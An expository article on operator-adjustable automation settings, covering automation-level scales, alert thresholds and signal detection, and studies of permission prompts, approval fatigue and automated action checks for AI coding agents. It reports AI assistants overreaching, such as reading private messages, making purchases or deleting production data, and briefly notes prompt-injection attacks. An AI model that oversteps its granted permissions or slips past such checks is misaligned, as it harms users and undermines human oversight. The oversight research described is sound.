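# Operator Adjustment of Automation Settings in Human-Machine Teams

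## Human-machine teams and their adjustable settings

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more automated systems that depend on each other's work. Examples include a pilot and an autopilot, a nurse and the monitors on a ward, and a programmer and an AI agent that edits the code. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes teaming from ordinary human-machine interaction, in which a person works a machine through an interface. In teaming, people and machines also pursue a shared objective.

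The operator is the person who works with the system during the task, not the people who designed it, own it or manage the operator. Designers usually leave operators some control through settings, which are values that change how the system behaves without anyone redesigning it. A nurse who makes an alarm less sensitive changes a setting, and so does a programmer who lets an AI agent edit files without asking first.

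Settings fall into five kinds. They govern how much the machine does alone (the automation level), the value at which it alerts or acts (the threshold), what it handles first (the priority), how long it waits (the response time), and which data it uses or shows (the information scope).

### Five kinds of setting in one search team

*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a search-and-rescue team in which one operator supervises a fleet of drones searching a large area for an unknown number of victims, for example after an earthquake. The drones' cameras take pictures in quick succession, and software attaches a confidence value to each suspected target, which the operator has to approve. The operator also chooses the drones' altitude and speed and two confidence thresholds, based on the area, any existing intelligence and the operator's own capabilities.

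Suppose a team like this is searching a flooded town with six drones. At first, each drone requests approval before it leaves its search lane for a closer look at something. After approving nearly every request for an hour, the operator lets the drones make these detours without asking. This raises the automation level, which is how much of a task the machine does without asking a person.

Some systems let the operator choose among named levels of automation. *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) describes software through which one operator supervises five exploring robots at three levels. At mission level, the robots select their own objectives and share their plans to avoid conflicts. At task level, the operator can send one robot to a chosen spot or disable some of its actions, and the robot works out the movements. At driver level, the operator steers continuously, although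 obstacle avoidance may stay on in the background. The operator can move a single robot or the whole team between levels during a mission.

A threshold is the value at which a system alerts, reports a match, acts or hands over to a person. If the drones' software reports every image with a confidence of at least 0.6, an image at 0.7 reaches the operator. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.8, that image is no longer shown. The operator then has fewer false alarms to check but is more likely to miss someone.

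Priority settings decide which task, goal or alert the system treats first. In MOSAIC they take the form of weights in a sum. Each robot scores every open objective as

utility = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

where each f is a feature of the objective, such as the reward for its type, the distance to it or the battery charge that the trip would use, and each w is a weight between −1 and 1 that the operator can configure. Apply this to the flooded town. A drone can inspect a rooftop 100 metres away, worth 30 points, or a riverbank 400 metres away, worth 50. If the reward has a weight of 1 and each metre a weight of −0.1, the rooftop scores 20 and the riverbank 10, so the drone flies to the rooftop. If the operator halves the weight on distance to −0.05, the scores become 25 and 30 and the drone goes to the riverbank first. The operator may only have meant to make the drones less reluctant to travel.

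A response-time setting fixes how long the system waits before it acts, alerts again or proceeds without an answer. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) uses the example of Drone Response, a system of emergency drones that search for a victim with onboard computer vision and may then drop a flotation device. (MAPE-K is a standard control loop for software that adjusts itself.) If a boat is about to reach the person, the drop could hinder the rescue and create a hazard. Suppose the drones over the flooded town carry such devices, and their software waits thirty seconds for an objection before each drop. The operator might want a shorter wait when no boat is in sight and two minutes when several are on the water.

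Information scope covers both the data that the system may use and the data that it shows to the operator. MOSAIC's planner roughly ranks objectives using a small set of features that the operator defines, with straight-line distance in place of the real route. It then computes route length and battery use only for the promising objectives. MOSAIC's operator sees a shared map as the main display, camera pictures as a secondary one, and battery and motor states on each robot's own screen. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, a NASA review by Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), describes a related choice between "push" and "pull". A system pushes information by sending it in anticipation of a need, and a user pulls information by asking for it. A drone operator who takes battery levels off the main screen and looks them up on request has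 moved them from push to pull.

Some settings fit more than one kind. Altitude is a flight parameter, but it also changes the data available to the rest of the team, because a drone that flies lower records finer detail over a narrower strip of ground.

### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale of automation levels comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators and sensors, with particular attention to the degree of automation. According to a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed the scale to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. The same book notes that critics faulted the scale for not giving designers guidance, which Sheridan and Verplank had never intended it to provide.

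The table follows Sheridan's 1992 wording, as Mosier and colleagues report it, and applies each level to dropping a flotation device.

| Level | Division of work | In the drone team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human makes all decisions | The operator finds a drop point and triggers the drop |
| 2 | The computer offers all alternatives | The screen lists every possible drop point |
| 3 | The computer offers some alternatives | The screen lists the best three |
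| 4 | The computer offers one alternative | The screen shows one recommended point |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The drone drops the device after the operator presses "approve" |
| 6 | The computer acts if the human does not veto in time | The drone drops the device after thirty seconds unless the operator objects |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the human | The drone drops the device and reports it |
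| 8 | The computer acts and informs the human on request | The operator learns of the drop by asking |
| 9 | The computer acts and informs the human if it so chooses | The software's own rules determine whether a report follows |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts autonomously | The operator has no part in the drop |

The largest practical change lies between levels 5 and 6. If the operator is busy elsewhere, the drop does not happen at level 5 but does at level 6. Level 6 also includes a time limit for the operator's response. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator knows about the machine's action, so these steps concern information scope as much as automation.

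Because of this overlap, changing one setting can also change another. Suppose the drone team is at level 6, where each detection starts a thirty-second countdown to a drop, and the operator needs fifteen seconds to check each detection. The operator can check two that arrive together, but if a third arrives with them, its countdown ends before the operator can check it, and the drop goes ahead. If the operator lowers the alert threshold and detections start arriving in threes instead of twos, some drops have in effect moved from level 6 to level 7.

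A level number also means little unless the scale is named. Mosier and colleagues compared Sheridan's scale with another ten-level scale, which Mica Endsley and David Kaber published in 1999. The two scales number similar levels differently. Sheridan's level 3, where the computer offers some alternatives, resembles level 7 on the other scale, where the person must select from the computer's list. Endsley and Kaber drew finer distinctions at the lower end, according to whether the person, the machine or both generate the options.

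A single number is even less adequate when a system automates several functions to different degrees. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. Mosier and colleagues give the example of an aid for acquiring information, which sounds a general alarm when less automated and gives an alert for the specific system at fault when more automated. For analysis, a less automated aid displays the data together, while a more automated one suggests a diagnosis. A decision aid may present a choice of actions or issue a command such as "climb". At the last stage, the machine may wait for consent or act without it.

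MOSAIC's level of automation varies widely between stages. Information acquisition is near the top of the scale because the scout robots travel and scan the ground without instruction. Analysis is also highly automated, with software combining laser measurements and camera images to propose rocks that may deserve study. Decision-making is much less automated. The operator decides whether a rock is of scientific interest, and once a robot with instruments has reached it, a geologist picks the exact measuring point on a picture. The operator then refines the position of the robot's arm before the measurement. A single rating for the whole system, such as "level 8" or "level 4", would therefore be wrong for about half of it. The search drones also gather and score images by themselves, while a person confirms each find.

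Some researchers combine stage and level into one concept, the degree of automation, which rises as the level rises and as automation reaches the later stages. Mosier and colleagues report that in 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, criticised levels for emphasising how functions are divided between people and computers over how the two can work together. This objection applies to both the degree of automation and the older scale. It is a strong argument against using the scale to plan a new system, but the scale and the stages are still adequate for recording what an operator changed, at which stage and by how much.

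### Fixed, adaptable and adaptive automation

Systems differ in who, if anyone, can change the level of automation. *What to Automate* (2013) explains that in traditional automation, designers set the type and level, which then stay fixed. For example, a drone has a fixed level of automation for dropping a device if it must always request approval first, even when the operator would prefer otherwise.

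With adaptable automation, the operator sets the level. *What to Automate* gives the aircraft autopilot as its example, because the pilot can adjust the level at any time. Adaptive automation changes its own level in response to the situation or the operator's state. For instance, the drone team's software might count the detections awaiting an answer and stop asking about detours once there are more than five.

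With adaptable automation, the operator always knows about a change because they made it, but they have to find time to make it, perhaps at the busiest moment of the search. Adaptive automation spares the operator this task by making the changes itself, but the operator then needs some way to notice that the division of work has shifted.

Many systems are both adaptable and adaptive. MOSAIC is mainly adaptable, but a robot suspends its own mission-level autonomy and waits when it needs a person to choose a measuring point. An adaptive system can also have adjustable parts. For example, the designer, a manager or the operator has to choose the threshold of five unanswered detections, depending on who has the right to change it.

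### Changing a setting and overriding a decision

An operator who disagrees with the machine can override a single decision or change a setting, and the two responses look alike at the time. Suppose the drones' software reports a floating tarpaulin as a person. The operator can reject the report, which leaves the system as it was. After repeated false reports, the operator might instead raise the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8, which affects every later image until someone changes it back.

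Rejecting a report and setting a threshold require different knowledge. To reject a report, the operator looks at the picture and judges it, so even a wrongly rejected report has been seen by someone. A new threshold applies to pictures that do not yet exist, and the operator will never see the ones it filters out, so a mistake in the setting leaves little evidence.

Guidance for engineers does not always distinguish settings from overrides. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) puts both under "directability", which requires that people be able to redirect a machine's priorities, switch between levels of autonomy, and override it or take manual control. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research, does make a similar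 distinction, though it is based more on authority than on duration. It classes the setting of automation levels and parameters, within which the robot then works, as control during operation. It places the power to override in the basic structure of the team, along with the limits on what each member may do.

Duration is the better test in doubtful cases. By this test, manual takeover in MOSAIC is a change of setting, even though it feels like an override, because it lasts until the operator releases the robot. Each robot's control program repeatedly checks whether the operator has put that robot under remote control, and selects no new objective while it is. If an operator steers a robot out of a ditch and forgets to hand control back, the team is one robot short until somebody notices.

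A setting also affects operators who did not choose it. If the day operator raises the threshold, the evening operator works with a filter set for the afternoon's light, debris and workload. Unless the day operator mentions the change, the two lack common ground, which is what team members know, and know that the others know, about the task and each other. McDermott and colleagues stress that a team has to update its common ground constantly.

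A setting that stays in effect can thus affect the team's coordination, its fit with the context and its competence. Coordination means ordering and timing the actions of people and machines so that they fit together. Context is the situation in which the system works, including terrain, weather, workload and what people need from the system at that moment. Competence is how well the person and machine do the task together, including how reliably the operator catches the machine's errors and the machine's checks catch the operator's.

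## Choosing the automation level

Adaptable automation lets operators decide how much the machine does, which makes sense only if they can tell how much help they need. Psychologists have tested this by giving people a simulated job with several levels of automation and recording which ones they pick. More recently, researchers have been able to study the same choice in ordinary work with AI coding agents, because programmers can raise an agent's automation level at any time and the software logs what they do.

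### Experiments with a choice of levels

People who can choose an automation level usually settle on one. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (Sauer and Chavaillaz, 2017) pooled five experiments in which 154 people ran a computer simulation of a complex work environment with up to six automation levels. About 95% of them had a clear favourite, which they used more than half of the time. Participants strongly preferred intermediate levels to those near either end of the scale. Most rarely switched, and when they did, they usually moved by a small step.

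Operators who keep to one automation level may have found the one that suits them. But operators seldom switch even when the machine's reliability changes, which would seem a good reason to reconsider. In one experiment, forty people trained for three hours on a process-control simulation that was either fully or 50% reliable, then worked for two and a half hours with a version that was either fully or 60% reliable. Most seldom changed level. They typically chose one that relieved them of most tasks but left the decisions to them, and the reliability of the training version had little effect on their performance.

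People seem to choose automation more for how easy it is to work with than for the results it produces. In *Influence of human-machine interactions and task demand on automation selection and use*, Navarro, Heuveline and colleagues (2018) asked people to choose repeatedly among four types of automation while they did tasks like those of a recreational pilot. The machine could stay out of the task, give warnings, act jointly with the person or take over a function. People tended to pick the type that offered the best interaction, not the most effective one, and the most advanced type was not the most popular. In three later experiments with repeated choices among four modes, people's earlier exposure to automation and the time they had spent using it affected their choices, while perceived performance, workload and trust were not the main influences. If habit matters this much, the level people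 use first may affect their choices for a long time.

Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, looked more directly at whether people choose well. They asked 36 students to pick out target lines and tones by how long they lasted. Target lines stayed on a screen for 125 milliseconds and the others for 250, while target tones sounded in earphones for 200 milliseconds and the others for 250. Software judged the same lines and tones and was right 90% of the time. The students could switch among four levels as often as they liked, with instructions to choose whatever helped them do best:

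- **Level 1:** the student judges alone.
- **Level 2:** the student answers, learns the machine's answer and may then change their own.
- **Level 3:** the left side works as at level 2 and the right side as at level 4.
- **Level 4:** the machine answers and the student has three seconds to veto it. (On Sheridan's ten-level scale, this would be level 6.)

The students' choices were broadly sensible. They spent 41% of their time at level 4 when they judged lines and tones together, compared with 30% when they judged only one of the two. Students who scored low on an attention-control questionnaire spent far more time at level 4 than at level 1. Hardly anyone used level 3, perhaps because it required two strategies at once.

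Thropp and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 32 other students, whom they assigned to level 2 or level 4 with no option to change. They scored performance with d′, a standard index of how well someone tells targets from non-targets:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of targets that the person reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that they report as targets. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. Software that reports 90% of the targets and 10% of the non-targets has a d′ of 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.6.

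Students with an assigned level averaged 2.84 for tones and 1.37 for lines, while those with a choice averaged 2.16 and 1.14. Thropp and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the difference. Choosing and switching may have taken attention away from the task, students may not have noticed that they needed more help, or they may have preferred a way of working that was not the most effective.

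This is weaker evidence against choice than it looks. The two groups took part in separate experiments, so students were not randomly assigned to have a choice or not. The averages for the students with a choice also include answers they gave before learning the machine's answer, which makes the gap look larger. Half of the students without a choice had to use level 4, where scores were higher (2.27, against 1.77 at level 2). Students with a choice spent only about a third of their time at that level. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from more help, not from the absence of a choice.

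Students assigned to level 2 scored 0.50 when they judged lines alone and 1.20 once they had the software's answer, still less than half of what the software would have scored on its own. The best choice for lines was to leave the judgment to the software and never veto it. Students had some reason to stay involved for tones, where people did about as well as the software or slightly better. Students who could choose their level did use level 4 more for lines than for tones, but still far less than they should have.

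Letting operators choose the automation level can benefit them even if they rarely change it. Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann (2024), in *Adaptable automation for a more human-centered work design?*, tested 93 novices and 126 air traffic controllers in two online studies. Some participants had automation that only analysed information, some had automation that also supported decisions, and others could switch between the two. Those who could switch rarely did, but having the option could still increase their sense of autonomy, and their satisfaction was high. Their performance and workload were no worse. Because each study compared these groups, the results are better evidence on whether offering a choice harms performance or increases workload, at least when there are only two options.

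### From approving each action to approving none

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files and runs commands for a programmer. One of the most widely used is Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, by default it asked for permission before acting, which corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan's scale. Users could raise the level for one kind of command by clicking "don't ask again" or writing a rule that allowed it. They could also bypass all permission checks, so that the agent acted without asking, whether or not the user was watching.

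Experienced users choose a higher automation level more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between one prompt and its next stop.

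Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve actions one at a time and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Another interpretation is that experienced users have mostly stopped reviewing. The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, emphasizes that experienced users intervene only slightly more often, even though they give the agent much more freedom.

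The February figures fit both readings. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing permission, but a user on full auto-approval can only interrupt it. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people stepped in no more often overall. The users with 750 sessions were also unusually active. The analysis of auto-approval covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These users may have wanted more automation from the start, in which case part of the rise in auto-approval reflects who kept using the product rather than changes in users' behavior.

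The reasons for interrupting are more informative. Anthropic had its own model classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In others, users had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic does not list preventing a harmful action among the common reasons. Most of these users were steering the agent, which requires attention, but not necessarily to the risks.

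### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests in a row. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless and deserve approval, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. But Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

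Part of the difference is probably due to how much information people see. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews approval systems and reports that plans and previews of file changes give people the most information, while the most common prompts show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Programmers may also reject a sound plan just to improve it, so a 39% rejection rate does not mean that people catch errors in 39% of plans.

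Many users respond to the prompts by raising the automation level. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command to an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

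Some users treat these settings as a way to get rid of a single prompt. Before a small user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of the 16 participants reported using "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. Someone who does this also approves every later request of the same kind, probably without thinking about any of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of file-handling problems with agents and finds that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31.

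Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it had no harmful effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. A classifier that judges each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

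The testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain this decline, but it cannot explain why testers missed about five in six dangerous commands near the start.

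The setting may explain some of those early misses. The testers were not working on their own code, had nothing to lose and may well have assumed that a test environment was safe. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 82.2% of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. The 13.6% may therefore underestimate how often people would catch the same command on a system they cared about. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells both the agent and the automated check.

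People did much better in an independent experiment than in Anthropic's. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60% of this overreach.

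Several differences could account for the gap between 60% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third were out of bounds, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command in a stream of technical requests. The tests also required different judgements. Some of the out-of-bounds actions in Yan's study were harmless enough that a sensible person might allow them, and 30 of the 34 people who approved actions individually let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Still, Yan's result makes it hard to argue that people can't review an agent's actions. How well they do so seems to depend heavily on the number and wording of the requests.

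Yan also let one group choose the automation level in advance. These 35 participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data). They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which deferred most of the decisions. When overreaching actions later came up for approval, this group approved 67% of them, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action individually. Overall, the group with rules blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. Yan extended recruitment for this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is not fully randomized. Still, it suggests that people who can set a level beforehand often avoid committing to one, and that being asked later does not guarantee a careful answer.

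Of the programmers who responded to Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said that they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved by default. A third said that they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people are reluctant to admit this or do not notice it. One interviewee complained that constant approvals defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since the person may only be tired of being asked. A tool that learned from such approvals would raise its own automation level because its user had stopped paying attention.

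### Different supervision or less of it

The argument that experienced users supervise differently is based on what they do besides answering the system's prompts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as finished) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change and which commands to run). When the user appeared to be an expert in the task, each prompt they wrote led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Sessions rated intermediate or higher ended in verified success 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices.

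These figures show that people can delegate most of the execution and still get good results if they understand the task. Expertise here means knowledge of the subject, so an accountant new to coding agents can be an expert, and a programmer with 750 sessions can be a novice in an unfamiliar subject. The figures therefore do not show that experience with the tool makes people better supervisors. Anthropic's model also judged both expertise and success from transcripts, so a user who gives precise instructions may look more expert partly because the session goes well.

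Independent logs confirm that people keep correcting agents. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 3.5–5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. That is closer to Anthropic's figure for new users than to its 9% for experienced ones. After about 46% of prompts, users let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. They did so about as often even when the agent wrote more than 99% of the code they kept.

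In its February study, Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. But in the independent logs that Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Those logs came from developers who publish their sessions and may not be typical, but the discrepancy is a reason not to count on the agent to ask when it needs supervision.

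Correcting an agent's finished work is a good way to supervise the result, but it is much less useful against actions that cause damage along the way, such as deleting data or exposing a password, because the final code may contain no trace of them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they review an agent's code and its actions, and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, which was not a significant difference.

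Developers who granted more autonomy also did not make up for it with more checks elsewhere. Wu and colleagues compared how much autonomy developers gave agents in 11 activities with how often they approved seven types of action without close review. More autonomy went with less review in 48 of the 77 combinations. It did not go with significantly more use of safeguards, such as restricted access, in any combination. However, 57% of the developers reported watching the agent's output and intervening when needed. Their most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

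Each reading is therefore right about a different part of the work. Experienced users still supervise the agent's direction and the quality of its code, so Anthropic's February interpretation is reasonable on that point. The evidence that they supervise its individual actions is weak, and a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns does little to strengthen it. Even supervision of the code has gaps. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the changes and found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, compared with 0.15 where people and the agent shared the writing and 0.12 where people wrote all of it.

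Developers also resemble the laboratory participants in how they choose a level. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. Developers did give agents high autonomy more often for testing than for planning (53% against 34%). Individual developers may still adjust the level from one activity to another, which could account for much of the remaining variation.

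Knowing about the dangers does not seem to make people choose more cautiously. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action. These data are self-reported by volunteers and cannot show causation, but they give reason to doubt that people will lower the automation level on their own once they understand the risk.

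Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to secrets or changes to production systems without careful review. These developers may be more careful in general, or a diff may give them something concrete to check that a one-line command does not.

### A new default

Anthropic responded to its August findings by replacing most of the prompts. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. In this mode, the automated check reviews each action and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude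 Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. Auto mode also suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code until the user switches to another mode.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans the following week. It promised to email administrators at large organisations before making the change. Users can still choose another mode, but the laboratory findings on habit suggest that many will keep the default. If so, Anthropic's choice of default will now influence the automation level more than most users' own decisions.

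Evidence from real use agrees with the experiment but is less certain. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates apply only to flagged sessions, an AI model graded the harm, and people who chose auto mode before it was the default may have differed in their work or their caution.

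In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the main argument that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation, especially for attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which would make a badly chosen automation level less harmful.

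Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This leaves the most consequential decisions to human reviewers, even though Anthropic took routine decisions away from them because they performed poorly in its own experiment. Reviewers may well do better when the system is their own and the requests are few. Yan's results offer some support for this, but nobody has yet repeated the dangerous-command test on programmers working on their own code.

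## Moving an alert threshold

A programmer who approves each of an agent's actions sees every action, but most monitoring systems alert their operators only to cases that pass a threshold. Operators can often move that threshold. The same mathematics applies to the search drones' confidence threshold, the match threshold in a police force's face-matching software and the alarm limits on a hospital monitor.

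### Two overlapping curves

Signal detection theory describes how to decide between two possibilities when the evidence is uncertain. For example, a factory monitor might measure how strongly each machine vibrates and alert a technician when a reading exceeds a threshold. Machines with a worn bearing vibrate more on average than healthy ones, but some healthy machines vibrate more than some faulty ones. On a graph, the readings from the two groups form overlapping bell curves, so no threshold can separate them perfectly.

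Every reading therefore has one of four outcomes. If the machine is faulty, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. If the machine is healthy, an alert is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection.

The monitor's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. Thropp and colleagues used this index to score students' judgments of lines and tones. A better sensor moves the curves apart and raises d′. Moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged and only trades misses against false alarms. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010) point out in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* that users can do little about a device's sensitivity but can easily shift its threshold.

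### A worked example

The best threshold depends on how common faults are and on what each outcome is worth. Let p be the probability that a machine is faulty, given its reading, and let V be the value of an outcome. An alert is worthwhile if its expected value is higher than that of silence:

p × V(hit) + (1 − p) × V(false alarm) > p × V(miss) + (1 − p) × V(correct rejection)

This rearranges to a condition on the odds of a fault:

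p / (1 − p) > (V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)) / (V(hit) − V(miss))

By Bayes' theorem, these odds equal the odds before the reading, P / (1 − P), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. P is the overall share of machines with a fault. The likelihood ratio is the height of the "faulty" curve at that reading divided by the height of the "healthy" curve. The monitor should therefore alert when the likelihood ratio exceeds

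β* = ((1 − P) / P) × ((V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)) / (V(hit) − V(miss)))

Rare faults and expensive false alarms push the best threshold up, while expensive misses push it down.

Suppose d′ is 2 and 5% of machines are faulty. A false alarm costs 1 unit because the technician inspects a healthy machine. A miss costs 20 units, and correct outcomes cost nothing. Then β* is 19 × 1/20, or 0.95. For two bell curves of equal width, the matching threshold is d′/2 + ln(β*)/d′, or about 0.97 standard deviations above the average healthy reading. The table shows the results for 1,000 machines, 50 of them faulty, at this threshold and four others.

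| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 1 | 475 | 9% | 498 |
| 0.97 | 42 | 8 | 157 | 21% | 309 |
| 1.5 | 35 | 15 | 63 | 35% | 372 |
| 2.0 | 25 | 25 | 22 | 54% | 522 |
| 2.75 | 11 | 39 | 3 | 80% | 776 |

Suppose the technician is tired of walking to healthy machines and raises the threshold from 0.97 to 2.0. False alarms drop from 157 to 22, and more than half of the alerts are correct, up from about a fifth. But the monitor misses 25 faults instead of 8, and the total cost rises from about 309 to 522.

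Four out of five alerts are false at the best threshold because a miss costs 20 times as much as an inspection. At that ratio, any machine with more than a 1 in 21 chance of a fault is worth inspecting. The technician may reasonably find the false alerts annoying, but the annoyance is not evidence of a bad setting.

Setting the threshold a quarter of a standard deviation too high or too low raises the cost by only about 5%. A large move, or a long series of small moves in the same direction, can raise it much more.

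### Why most alerts can be false

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, and the negative predictive value is the share of cases without an alert in which no event occurred. Both depend on how common events are, whereas the hit and false-alarm rates do not.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) explain in *System operator response to warnings of danger* that positive predictive value is often low, even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds, because dangerous conditions are usually so rare. If only one machine in 1,000 had a fault, the vibration monitor with its threshold at 0.97 would be right in about one alert out of 200. The best threshold would rise to almost 3, and even then only about 10% of alerts would be correct.

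The share of correct alerts can badly mislead an operator who uses it to judge a monitor. The share falls when faults become rarer, perhaps because maintenance has improved, even though the monitor works as before. A hospital or factory that copies a threshold from another site may also get very different alerts from an identical device.

### The "cry wolf" effect

The costs in the table assume that the technician inspects every machine that triggers an alert. Getty and colleagues note that operators often respond slowly, or not at all, to warnings with a low positive predictive value. Psychologists call this the "cry wolf" effect.

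If the technician ignores a third of the alerts at the 0.97 threshold, without knowing which are true, the factory catches about 28 faults instead of 42, and the cost rises from 309 to about 540. At a threshold of 1.5, the cost would be 372 if the same technician answered every alert. Ignoring one alert in eleven at the lower threshold is enough to make the higher one better.

In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled the automated monitor and the person as two imperfect detectors with partly related information. After an alert, the person can examine the data and confirm or reject it. In the model, the threshold that gives the automated monitor its best hit and false-alarm rates, which designers usually choose, is not the best one for the person and machine together. They concluded that designers could gain a lot by taking the operator's workload into account when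 setting the threshold.

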